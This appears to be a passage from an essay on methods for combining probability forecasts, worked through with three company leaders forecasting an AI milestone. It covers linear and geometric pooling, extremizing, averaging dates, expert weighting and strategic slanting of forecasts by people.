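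The geometric pool does preserve some patterns of independence. Suppose the leaders agree that the arrival date affects both the price of chips and the company's hiring, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. Pennock and Wellman show that the geometric pool preserves this structure, in which two things share a cause. It generally doesn't preserve independence between two things that share an effect, as early arrival and the law do in the example of the product delay.

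### Does the lost independence matter?

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, show how someone can lose money by averaging forecasts that treat events as independent, because the average may not treat them that way. A gambler knows that a coin's tosses are independent and that its chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. The gambler averages the forecasts for those two extremes, which gives a 0.13 chance of two heads and a 0.17 chance of heads followed by tails.

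An opponent sells the gambler a $13 ticket that pays $100 for two heads, and buys from the gambler a $25.50 ticket that pays $150 for heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by the gambler's numbers. But if the true chance of heads is 0.3, the opponent makes $10 per round on average. The opponent can expect a profit whenever the true chance is strictly between 0.1 and 0.5.

The bets are fair if the true chance of heads is exactly 0.1 or 0.5, so averaging is harmless if one of the two forecasts is exactly right and nobody knows which. In that case, the first toss is evidence about the second, because heads makes the 0.5 forecast more likely to be right. The loss comes from treating the two forecasts as the only possibilities when the truth could be in between, which is probably the case at A and C's company.

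Some independences aren't worth preserving when forecasts are combined. On a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling four or less, because the chance of both is 1/3, which equals 1/2 × 2/3. No mechanism makes these events independent, and loading the die slightly would usually make them dependent. Dietrich and List call such an independence accidental, and think it more plausible to preserve only independences that reflect how causes work. Kyburg and Pittarelli similarly accept that losing an independence that is only a numerical artefact isn't a flaw in a pooling method.

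The company should therefore ask A and C why they consider the law and the date unrelated. They answer that politics will decide the vote and that the law would come too late to affect the date, which is a claim about causes. If they had written down two numbers without thinking about a connection, the company would have little reason to keep the law and the date unrelated in the combined forecast.

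### Pooling the basic questions first

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops *premise-based pooling*, one way to preserve members' agreement that two events are independent. The group pools its probabilities for the basic questions, called premises, and calculates all other probabilities from the results. Here the company averages its leaders' forecasts to get a 0.325 chance of early arrival and a 0.50 chance of a law. A and C agree that these events are independent, so the company multiplies the two averages to get a 0.1625 chance of both.

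If the leaders thought the two were connected, the company would also need to estimate their correlation, perhaps by averaging the leaders' own estimates. With a correlation of −0.2, the chance of both would be 0.1625 − 0.2 × √(0.325 × 0.675 × 0.50 × 0.50), or about 0.12.

Dietrich and List argue that this matches how people usually form such opinions. Someone who is asked for the chance of "rain and heat" will probably think about rain, then heat, then whether the two tend to occur together. Beliefs about the combination add no information about its parts if they come from beliefs about those parts.

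The drawback is that this can produce a forecast no leader accepts. A gives early arrival with a law a chance of 0.12 and C gives it 0.04, but the company would report 0.16, which is higher than either. Both leaders think this outcome is unlikely, A because he or she doubts the law and C because he or she doubts the early date.

Whether 0.16 is unreasonable depends on what each leader knows. If A is the expert on AI and C is the expert on politics, the company should use A's forecast for the date and C's for the law. The chance of both is then 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, four times the higher of the leaders' own estimates for the combination. Averaging those estimates could never give a figure this high. If neither leader is more expert on either question, a figure above both of their estimates is harder to defend.

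Someone also has to decide which questions are basic, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test can decide this. Suppose the company chose "a law" and "early arrival without a law" as its premises. The leaders' average forecasts for these are 0.50 and 0.245. If the law and the date are independent, the chance of early arrival must then be 0.245 / 0.50 = 0.49, instead of 0.325.

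Dietrich and List suggest counting an event as basic if a simple sentence can describe it without words such as "and", "or" and "not". This test would exclude "early arrival without a law", although somebody could get around it by inventing a term such as "unlicensed arrival". The leaders can guard against this better by agreeing on the premises before they give any numbers.

### Who chooses the categories

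The geometric pool gives a 26% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 if the company pools all three periods together, but 24% if it asks only whether the milestone will come by then. The 24% is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.643), where 0.208 is the cube root of the product of the three "yes" probabilities and 0.643 is the cube root of the product of the three "no" probabilities.

The difference arises because the leaders disagree about how to divide the later dates. Such disagreement always lowers the share of the category being split. When the company splits "after 2027" into "2028 to 2030" and "after 2030", the combined score for those later dates falls from 0.643 to 0.587, so the first period's share rises.

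A form designer who wants a higher figure for 2027 can keep dividing the later periods. Suppose the form divides "after 2030" at the end of 2040. A splits 0.10 into 0.09 and 0.01, B splits 0.30 into 0.20 and 0.10, and C splits 0.70 into 0.14 and 0.56. The combined chance for the end of 2027 rises from 24% to 28%, although no leader has changed their mind. Splitting 2027 into months could lower it.

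The company also can't pool each period as a separate yes-or-no question. The geometric pool would then give 0.24, 0.31 and 0.32, which add up to only 0.88. Instead, the company has to calculate every figure from one fixed table of outcomes. This makes it harder to add a question later, since it could change figures the company has already published.

The linear pool gives 32% for the end of 2027 however the company divides the other dates. McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence is equivalent to this kind of stability. Kyburg and Pittarelli don't consider this stability an advantage, because answers to other questions can show whom to trust. They imagine someone who asks two professors whether former US president Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. One gives New Jersey 0.85 and the other 0.90, so equal weights look sensible. But the second professor is also certain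 that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A linear pool with fixed weights can't take this into account when combining their answers about his home.

The company can use such information when it chooses the weights, but it must then use the same weights for every period. Otherwise the combined probabilities may not add up to 1, as in the previous section, where they came to more than 1.15. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, proves that this restriction is unavoidable.

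Suppose all three leaders move the probability they gave to the first period into the second, which they had given zero. Their numbers for the third period haven't changed, so the company's figure for it can't change either. To keep the total the same, the company's figure for the second period must equal its old figure for the first. The two periods therefore need the same formula, including the same weights. If A has half the weight in the first period and a third in the second, the move turns 0.39 into 0.32, and the company's total falls by seven percentage points.

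The company could still use unequal weights and then make the probabilities add up to 1, either by subtracting the same amount from each period's probability or by dividing each by the same number. Both methods give about 0.34 for the end of 2027. But that figure then depends on what the leaders said about later periods, so the linear pool no longer prevents whoever draws up the categories from influencing the result.

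A similar choice comes up when a leader's probabilities don't add up to one. The best response is to ask the leader to correct them, but this isn't always possible. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic a probability of 0.5 and no pandemic 0.1, while Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Adding the same amount to both of an expert's numbers, so that they total one, changes Amira's probability of a pandemic to 0.7 and Benito's to 0.3. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor instead gives 0.83 and 0.25.

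Pettigrew proves that the order of repairing and pooling makes no difference if the company uses the first repair with the linear pool or the second with the geometric pool. With the other pairings, the order can matter. For example, repairing the flu forecasts by multiplication and then averaging them gives a 54% chance of a pandemic, but averaging first gives 50%.

The geometric pool is stable when evidence arrives, and the linear pool is stable when the categories change. With more than two outcomes, no rule that preserves a unanimous forecast can be stable in both cases unless it gives one person all the weight. Pennock and Wellman credit Genest with proving this in 1984.

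### Votes that contradict each other

Some boards would rather vote than calculate probabilities. Suppose the company will pay to speed up its security work only if two things are true: AI will match top experts by the end of 2030, and a foreign state could steal the model weights under the present plan. Each leader votes yes to any statement they consider more likely than not.

| | Experts matched by end of 2030? | Could a state steal the weights? | Pay for faster work? |
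|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each leader is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for paying and then refuses to pay. Dietrich and List (2023) use a table with the same pattern in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* and state the general result behind it. Suppose a group decides yes or no separately on each of a full set of linked propositions, its decisions must always be consistent, and it accepts any set of answers that all its members share. The only rule that meets these conditions is to let one person decide everything. This result is a counterpart of Arrow's theorem, which is about combining people's rankings of options.

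Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the averages in the table are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are consistent because two events can each be likely without being likely to happen together.

But the contradiction comes back if the company turns its averages into yes-or-no answers. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of theft at 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90, and treat it as independent of the arrival date. They then put the chance that both conditions hold at 0.18, 0.63 and 0.27. The averages are 0.63 for the milestone, 0.67 for theft and 0.36 for both. If the company called anything above 50% "expected", it would be saying that it expects each condition to hold but doesn't expect both to.

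Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that turn individual probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs for the group. Under these rules, the group must judge each proposition separately, accept whatever follows from its beliefs, accept what everyone is certain of, and reject what everyone gives a probability of zero. If the propositions are connected enough, the only rules that qualify are *oligarchies*, in which the group believes something only when every member of a fixed subgroup is certain of it. If the rule must also treat everyone equally, every member of the group has to be certain. A, B and C aren't certain about any of the three periods, so their company would have no beliefs about when the milestone will come.

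Rounding can also stop the combined probabilities from adding up to 1. All the numbers in the leaders' original table are multiples of 0.05. If the company rounds its average forecast in the same way, it gets 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35, which add up to 0.95. By a theorem in Wagner's lecture, a group that may use only a limited set of probabilities and pools each of three or more outcomes separately must either copy one person's forecast or always give the same forecast, regardless of what anyone thinks. The company can avoid this by calculating with unrounded figures and rounding only what it prints.

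If the board insists on voting, it can vote on the two conditions and let the results determine the decision. It would then pay for the faster work, although A and C both think this is unnecessary. Or it can vote only on whether to pay, which respects their opinion but leaves the company without an agreed reason for its decision. The choice of procedure decides the outcome, so the board should make it before anyone knows how the members will vote. A less arbitrary approach is to keep the 0.36 and ask whether a risk of that size justifies the cost.

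### Which rule fails which requirement

The table assumes the company calculates all its geometric or multiplicative figures from one set of outcomes. The premise-based row assumes that the company averages the premises with fixed weights and that the leaders consider the premises independent.

| Rule | Same result if updating comes before or after pooling | Keeps independence that all leaders accept | Same figures if the categories change | Consistent answers |
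|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fixed weights | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Linear pool, weights updated on evidence | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Geometric pool | Passes | Passes for two yes-or-no questions alone, can fail with more | Fails | Passes |
| Multiplicative pool, flat prior | Fails | Passes for two yes-or-no questions alone, can fail with more | Fails | Passes |
| Premise-based pooling | Fails | Passes for the premises | Passes for the premises, but other figures depend on which premises the company chooses | Passes |
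| Majority vote on each question | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Passes | Fails |

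## Weights, shared evidence and the forecasting record

No pooling rule passes every test of coherence, so A, B and C might reasonably ask which has been most accurate. Researchers have compared the rules on thousands of questions with known answers, but most of those questions were short-term, and most of the human crowds had many more than three members.

### Tests on resolved questions

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla compared rules for combining forecasts, using 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. One rule was the *geometric mean of odds*, which is the geometric pool for a single yes-or-no question. For the end of 2027, A's odds are 1.5, B's are 0.43 and C's are 0.05, so their geometric mean is 0.32, a probability of 24%.

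Sevilla tried each rule with equal weights and then with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better in both halves of the table. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favored | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.439 | 0.392 |
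| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.377 | 0.340 |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, but the differences are small. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds improves the Brier score by 0.008. Favoring recent forecasts improves the mean's score by 0.016, twice as much. A company may therefore gain more from asking its leaders for updated forecasts than from changing how it combines them.

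The bottom two rows have an unfair advantage because they rely on how the questions resolved. Sevilla extremized away from 50% by raising the odds to a power of about 1.5, chosen because it gave nearly the best log score on these same questions. A power of 2.5, on nearly the same questions, gave a worse log score than not extremizing. The 36% in the last row is the share of questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew in advance.

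Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) had already found, in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, that extremizing helped with geopolitical forecasts. They used predictions of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Their formula, which raises the geometric mean of the odds to a power fitted to the data, beat several widely used rules. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean and the median, and the formula beat them on Brier score even though its assumptions about how forecasts are distributed were wrong.

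But 69 events weren't enough to settle how far to extremize. The best power was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. For A, B and C, the lower power would turn 24% into 21%, and the higher would turn it into 1%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014), explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 0.95 can be at most 0.05 too high but much too low, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric mean of odds. Second, each forecaster hedges because others may know something they don't, but the group as a whole is missing less information. If a company already uses the geometric mean of odds, only the second reason supports making the result more extreme, and it applies only if the forecasters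 know different things.

### Newer tests, mostly with AI forecasters

Researchers now often compare pooling rules on forecasts by AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions. In the technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), single AI forecasts on 1,610 questions had an average error score of 0.1182. Pooling ten forecasts per question reduced this to almost the same score with the mean (0.1140) and the median (0.1138). Adding an AI "supervisor" to investigate disagreements between the forecasts improved substantially on the mean, so it helped more than switching from the mean to the median.

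In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups. They tested how often pooling the forecasts of two weaker members of a group could match or beat its best member. Across 1,121 pairs, the simple mean did so 6.2% of the time, the geometric mean of odds 4.6%, and a linear pool with fitted weights 28.1%.

Fitting those weights took at least 500 resolved questions per group. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. The simple mean did at least as well as both members in only 66% of pairs. In the other third, using the better forecaster alone would have been more accurate, but only if someone had known in advance which one that was.

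*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and median forecasts of thirty-person crowds in forecasting tournaments. The median generally did better, probably because a few wild forecasts affect it less. With three people, however, the median is the middle person's forecast. The company would adopt B's 0.30 and 0.70 and ignore how far A's and C's forecasts were from B's.

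### What three colleagues gain by averaging

Averaging helps mostly by cancelling noise, the random errors that differ from person to person. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that noise reduction explains almost all of averaging's benefit in geopolitical tournaments. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of the forecasters' information.

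Averaging forecasts removes much less error when the forecasters make the same mistakes. If n forecasters have equally large errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging leaves a fraction (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the error variance. With uncorrelated errors, averaging three forecasts leaves 33% of the variance and averaging thirty leaves 3%. With a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for colleagues who read the same reports, three forecasts leave 73% and thirty leave 61%. At that correlation, A, B and C together would be worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

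Adding another executive from the same company would therefore help less than adding an outsider who follows different evidence, even if the outsider is a slightly worse forecaster.

### The theoretical case for extremizing

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should estimate the coin's chance of heads at 2/3, but together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4. The average of their estimates is therefore too close to the starting estimate of 1/2, and extremizing corrects this by moving it further away.

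In practice, whoever combines the forecasts rarely knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a rule that performs reasonably well however much it overlaps, as long as each extra piece of evidence adds less when more is already known. Their rule moves the average away from the experts' shared prior:

group forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

Here d is the extremizing factor, and d = 1 leaves the average unchanged. For k experts they recommend d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1). This is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.42 for three, and approaches 1.73 as the number of experts grows.

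A rule's score is how much it reduces the squared error of the prior, as a percentage of the reduction possible with all the experts' evidence. With three experts, picking one at random guarantees 33%, and averaging guarantees 52%. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 56%. Averaging and then extremizing, which moves the average 1.42 times as far from the prior, guarantees 60%.

These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that extremizing is best for a particular group. Neyman and Roughgarden also work out two extreme cases, one in which all the experts have the same evidence and one in which their evidence is independent. For three experts, their formulas give these shares of the possible improvement:

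| Extremizing factor | Same evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | −300% | 100% |

If the experts all have the same evidence, a factor of 1.5 wastes a quarter of what they know. A factor of 3 produces four times the squared error of ignoring them.

Whether extremizing raises or lowers the average depends on the prior. If A, B and C all started at 10% for the end of 2027, extremizing by 1.42 would raise their average from 32% to 41%. If they all started at 50%, the same extremizing would lower their average from 32% to 24%. Forecasters who habitually extremize away from 50% are assuming a prior of 50%, which hardly anyone would have given for a milestone like this.

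When Sevilla showed Neyman a draft of the Metaculus test, Neyman cautioned that the theory was about estimating quantities, not odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspects that people should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because this suggests that the forecasters know the same things. The wide gap between A, B and C isn't a reason to extremize more, because the company's records show that they have the same evidence and read it differently.

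Some averages should move closer to the prior. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. It did this much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, as they do here with a prior of 0.10, since A and B are above it and C is below.

### How 59% ends up in three years

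Suppose the company raises the geometric mean of odds to the power of 1.5, as Sevilla did. The odds for the end of 2027 fall from 0.32 to 0.18, and those for the end of 2030 rise from 2.08 to 3. The company then converts both odds to probabilities and subtracts the first from the second to get the chance for the years in between.

| | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
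| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 43% | 68% |
| Raised to the power of 1.5 | 16% | 59% | 75% |
| Raised to the power of 3 | 3% | 87% | 90% |

The company now gives 2028 to 2030 a 59% chance, although none of its leaders gives those years more than 40%. With a power of 3, which simply multiplies the leaders' odds together, the company would be almost certain of those years.

This happens whenever a cumulative forecast crosses 50%. Extremizing lowers the early part of the curve and raises the later part, which concentrates probability in the middle. That might be justified if each leader had separate evidence, because together they would know much more about the date than any one of them. But A, B and C share most of their evidence, so the forecast would be narrower only because the same evidence was counted more than once. This would be most dangerous for the security deadline, because the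 work finishes at the end of 2028 and a manager who saw only 16% for 2027 might decide not to speed it up.

The 59% isn't even stable, because probabilities pooled as separate yes-or-no questions don't sum consistently. If the company applies the same rule directly to the leaders' forecasts for 2028 to 2030, it gets 24%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to the geometric mean of odds for the same reason.

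The company could avoid the contradiction by extremizing a whole forecast at once. Here are two ways to do it, beside the method above:

| Method | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds at each date, to the power of 1.5 | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| Geometric pool of all three periods, to the power of 1.5, rescaled | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| Linear pool, moved away from a prior of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 by a factor of 1.42 | 41% | 32% | 27% |

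All three methods use a similar amount of extremizing, but their probabilities for the end of 2027 range from 16% to 41%. The differences come from assumptions about the leaders' starting estimates, which the company hasn't tested.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the geometric pool needs no extremizing when two forecasts repeat the same evidence. A, B and C are close to that case, so they should not extremize their pooled forecast. An institute whose members hold separate confidential evidence has more reason to extremize, if they can agree on a prior.

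### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

Leaders often find it more natural to average dates. If one says 2028 and another says 2032, they settle on 2030. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, a 2013 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler, compares the two methods. A *quantile* here is the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a fixed chance, such as 10% or 50%.

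Averaging probabilities and averaging dates can give very different results. Suppose one person is certain that the milestone will come in 2028, and another is certain of 2048. Averaging their probabilities gives each year a 50% chance. Averaging their dates gives 2038 with certainty, although both of them have ruled it out. Both forecasts have a mean date of 2038, but the second no longer shows that the two people disagree. In general, averaging dates at every probability level gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, and never a wider spread.

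If the forecasts of A, B and C start in January 2027 and each leader spreads their probability evenly within each period, A reaches 15% in early April 2027, B in early July 2027 and C in mid-March 2029. Those dates average to about the end of 2027, so the company would report a 15% chance by then if it averaged dates. That is less than half the 32% it gets by averaging probabilities, because C's later date offsets most of A's and B's concern about 2027.

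The effect on the 50% date can be even larger. A's probability reaches 50% at the end of October 2027 and B's in mid-2029. Moving C's 50% date from mid-2045 to mid-2075 moves the average of the three dates from spring 2034 to spring 2044, but the average of their probabilities reaches 50% in autumn 2029 in both cases. If C thinks the milestone will probably never come, C has no 50% date to average.

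Averaging dates makes more sense than averaging probabilities when forecasters agree about how uncertain to be and differ only because each has made a random error in some input. Averaging their dates then partly cancels the errors, while averaging their probabilities would make the group's forecast too uncertain. As of August 2026, the three AI Futures forecasters' 50% dates for an Automated Coder average to December 2028, within about 13 months of each forecaster's date. Their 90% dates average to 2050, 20 years from both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

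A and C disagree about how AI progress works, so averaging their dates gives a forecast that neither holds. If the company wants to publish a date, it should average the probabilities and then read the date from the resulting curve.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An organization could give its better forecasters more weight, but *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex methods need large sets of past forecasts, which human experts rarely have. It adds that, according to prevailing wisdom, simple averages usually do better. Peng and colleagues found that fitted weights did much better than equal ones, but they had hundreds of resolved questions to learn from.

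Suppose A's forecasts typically have half the squared error of B's or C's, and the three leaders' errors are unrelated. The best weights are then one-half for A and one-quarter for each of the others. These weights reduce the squared error of the group's forecast by 10% compared with equal weights. If the company wrongly picks B as the best forecaster and gives B half the weight, the squared error is 24% higher than with equal weights. The company would have to pick the right person about 70% of the time to do as well on average as it would with equal weights.

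Identifying the better forecaster takes a long record. Suppose C's true average Brier score is 0.04 worse than A's, and the gap between their scores typically varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next. After 20 questions, luck alone can produce a difference as large as the real one. The real difference reaches twice the typical error after about 100 questions.

Overlapping evidence may be a better reason for unequal weights, because the company can check for it without waiting for questions to resolve. If A and B got their view of AI progress from the same research team and C had separate sources, equal weights would count that team twice. Giving A and B a quarter each and C a half would lower the linear pool for the end of 2027 from 32% to 25%. This argument doesn't apply to A, B and C, who already have the same evidence, but it would apply to a committee of eight with five members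 from one department.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, published in 1991, is the best-known way to weight experts by performance when they have no long record. The organizer writes at least ten or so test questions about quantities that the experts don't know but the organizer does or soon will. For each question, each expert gives three values, which they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

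The organizer then calculates two scores for each expert. *Calibration* is the probability of a record at least as bad as the expert's if the expert's stated probabilities were right. *Information* is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

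In a simplified version for A, B and C, each leader gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, such as the best score on an AI test next June. All three give ranges of similar width, so only calibration matters. For a well-calibrated person, the true value should fall outside about one range in ten.

| Leader | Misses out of ten | Chance of at least that many if well calibrated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
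| A | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 1 | 65% | 70% |
| C | 2 | 26% | 28% |

With these weights, the linear pool's probability for the end of 2027 falls from 32% to 23%. If just one of C's misses on the test questions had been a hit, B and C would each have a weight of about 49%, and the company's forecast would be 18%, five percentage points lower.

The test questions also have to require the same skill as forecasting advanced AI. Someone who gives excellent ranges for next June's test scores may know a lot about current AI models but have no special insight into the 2030s. Ten questions are still useful for feedback. If four of A's ten ranges miss, A should probably widen their timeline too, and the company can ask for a new forecast without changing anyone's weight.

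### How past AI forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a rare comparison of AI specialists with generalists who have excellent forecasting records. In 2022, participants forecast the best AI scores by mid-2025 on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

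The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while AI experts had assigned 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, did worse.

All four results came from the same few years of AI progress, so they are closer to one surprise than four. They are still a good reason not to give someone's AI forecasts extra weight because they excel at forecasting elections and wars. Before the results were known, Hadshar warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill carried over to technical fields or distant dates. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in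 a single year by 2070. The median for the same event by 2100 was only 3%, which would be impossible if everyone's answers were consistent.

*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, forecasting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Events that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

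The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

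The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They explain why they prefer the categories, but they were grading their own work, and someone else could have reported a much better result from the same data.

C, the company's sceptic, might cite the 65% as a reason to give A less weight. That would have looked sensible in February, but by November the same forecasters had seen AI progress speed up so much that they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. A year of results can show whose forecasts were too fast or too slow that year, but it is a much weaker guide to whose will be right when the pace changes.

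### When staff choose the weights

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, once weighted published timelines by how much its own staff trusted each one. The staff rated five formal models separately from five judgment-based forecasts, and Epoch averaged their ratings to get the weights. The review used forecasts up to about January 2023, so the dates are now only of historical interest.

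Among the models, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" got the most weight, 0.50. It estimates when the computing power to match biological intelligence will become affordable. A model based on how rarely ambitious research goals succeed in a given year got 0.28. The weighted linear average of all five models put the chance of advanced AI at 8% by 2030 and 50% by 2089. Among the judgment-based forecasts, the forecasting team Samotsvety got the most weight, 0.40. Epoch combined the judgment-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of odds, which put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2045.

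The two medians are 44 years apart, partly because Epoch used a different rule for each group. Epoch warned that the results for the models depended on the weights, and even more on the method of aggregation. In its published figures, the linear pool of the five models gives roughly 29% by 2050 with the group's average weights, and the geometric mean of odds gives 24% with the same weights. The linear pool gives about 26% with one staff member's weights and about 41% with another's.

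The staff could not check their ratings against results because none of the models had a record of forecasting advanced AI. The weights were therefore also opinions about AI, and a person who expects AI soon may well find a model with early dates more believable. Company leaders who rate one another would have the same problem. A would probably rate B above C, and C would probably do the reverse.

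### What carries over to three executives

The advice to keep forecasts current should carry over well, because old forecasts don't reflect new evidence, however many people made them. The preference for the geometric mean of odds over the simple mean carries over less well. On Metaculus, the geometric mean did better by 0.008 on average, but for a single event either method can do better by more than ten times that amount.

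| Chance given to end of 2027 | Squared error if the milestone comes by then | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean, 32% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 24% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Extremized, 16% | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The company won't learn which rule is better from what happens in 2027, because the lowest probability will look best if the milestone doesn't come and the highest will look best if it does.

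The extremizing factors from these tests shouldn't carry over at all to three colleagues who share evidence. They came from large groups whose members had at least some separate information, and researchers could check the factors against the answers. Metaculus users were collectively clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so even that site would have needed a different factor later. The three colleagues also have no resolved questions from which to estimate their own factor.

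The company can start building a forecasting record now. If each leader answers 25 short-term questions about AI every quarter, the company will have about 100 results for each leader by the end of 2027. That is barely enough to detect a real difference between two leaders, and it would show only who is better at short-term questions.

Until then, A, B and C should use equal weights and no extremizing, and show the range of their individual forecasts beside the pooled figure. Some differences between formulas won't affect what they do. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 pool to between 0.55 and 0.86 depending on the formula, but four of the formulas lead to the same decision if all that matters is whether the chance is above 50%. If the board would pay to speed up the security work at any chance above 20%, it would pay at either 24% or 32%. Only the extremized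 16% would change the decision, and the company has no good evidence for that figure.

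## When leaders slant their forecasts

A simple average is useful to the company only if A, B and C report what they believe. Suppose the board will move part of the product budget to security if the average chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 passes 35%. The honest reports are 60%, 30% and 5%, which average 31.7%, so the board would not move the money. A can change that decision by reporting anything above 70%. A report of 75%, for example, raises the average to 36.7%.

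C may expect this and try to offset it. To bring the average back to 31.7%, C would have to report −0.10. The lowest possible report is 0, which brings the average down to 35%, just low enough to stop the transfer. But A can then raise the report to 0.80, and C can't go any lower to offset it.

A leader who wants a high figure can move the average further here than one who wants a low figure, because C's forecast is already near the bottom of the scale. A could raise the average from its honest value to 45% by claiming certainty, but C could lower it only to 30%. C has more influence over the geometric pool and could cut it from 26% to 14% by reporting 0.5%. To get the pool past 35%, A would have to report about 86%, taking the extra probability from the 2028 to 2030 period.

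### Slanting to get a decision

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers a close parallel to A's situation. All its members forecast inflation, but only some can vote at a time. *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) found that non-voters who favored higher rates systematically forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favored lower rates forecast less. Non-voters can't raise rates directly, but they may persuade voting members to do so by forecasting high inflation.

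Voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) show a similar pattern. Those who voted for a higher interest rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment, according to *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017).

This could be honest, since anyone who expects high inflation has a good reason to want higher rates. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2017) found that members' lifetime experience of inflation helped to predict their votes, which suggests that many of their differences are sincere. But that experience should affect a member's forecast whether or not the member has a vote, so Tillmann's contrast between voters and non-voters is the better evidence of strategy. The company has the same difficulty judging A's forecast, since A may want more security spending because A expects advanced AI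 soon.

A fixed threshold can encourage over-optimistic forecasts. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their government deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the global financial crisis only one official two-year forecast from a euro country showed a deficit above that limit. Actual deficits exceeded it much more often.

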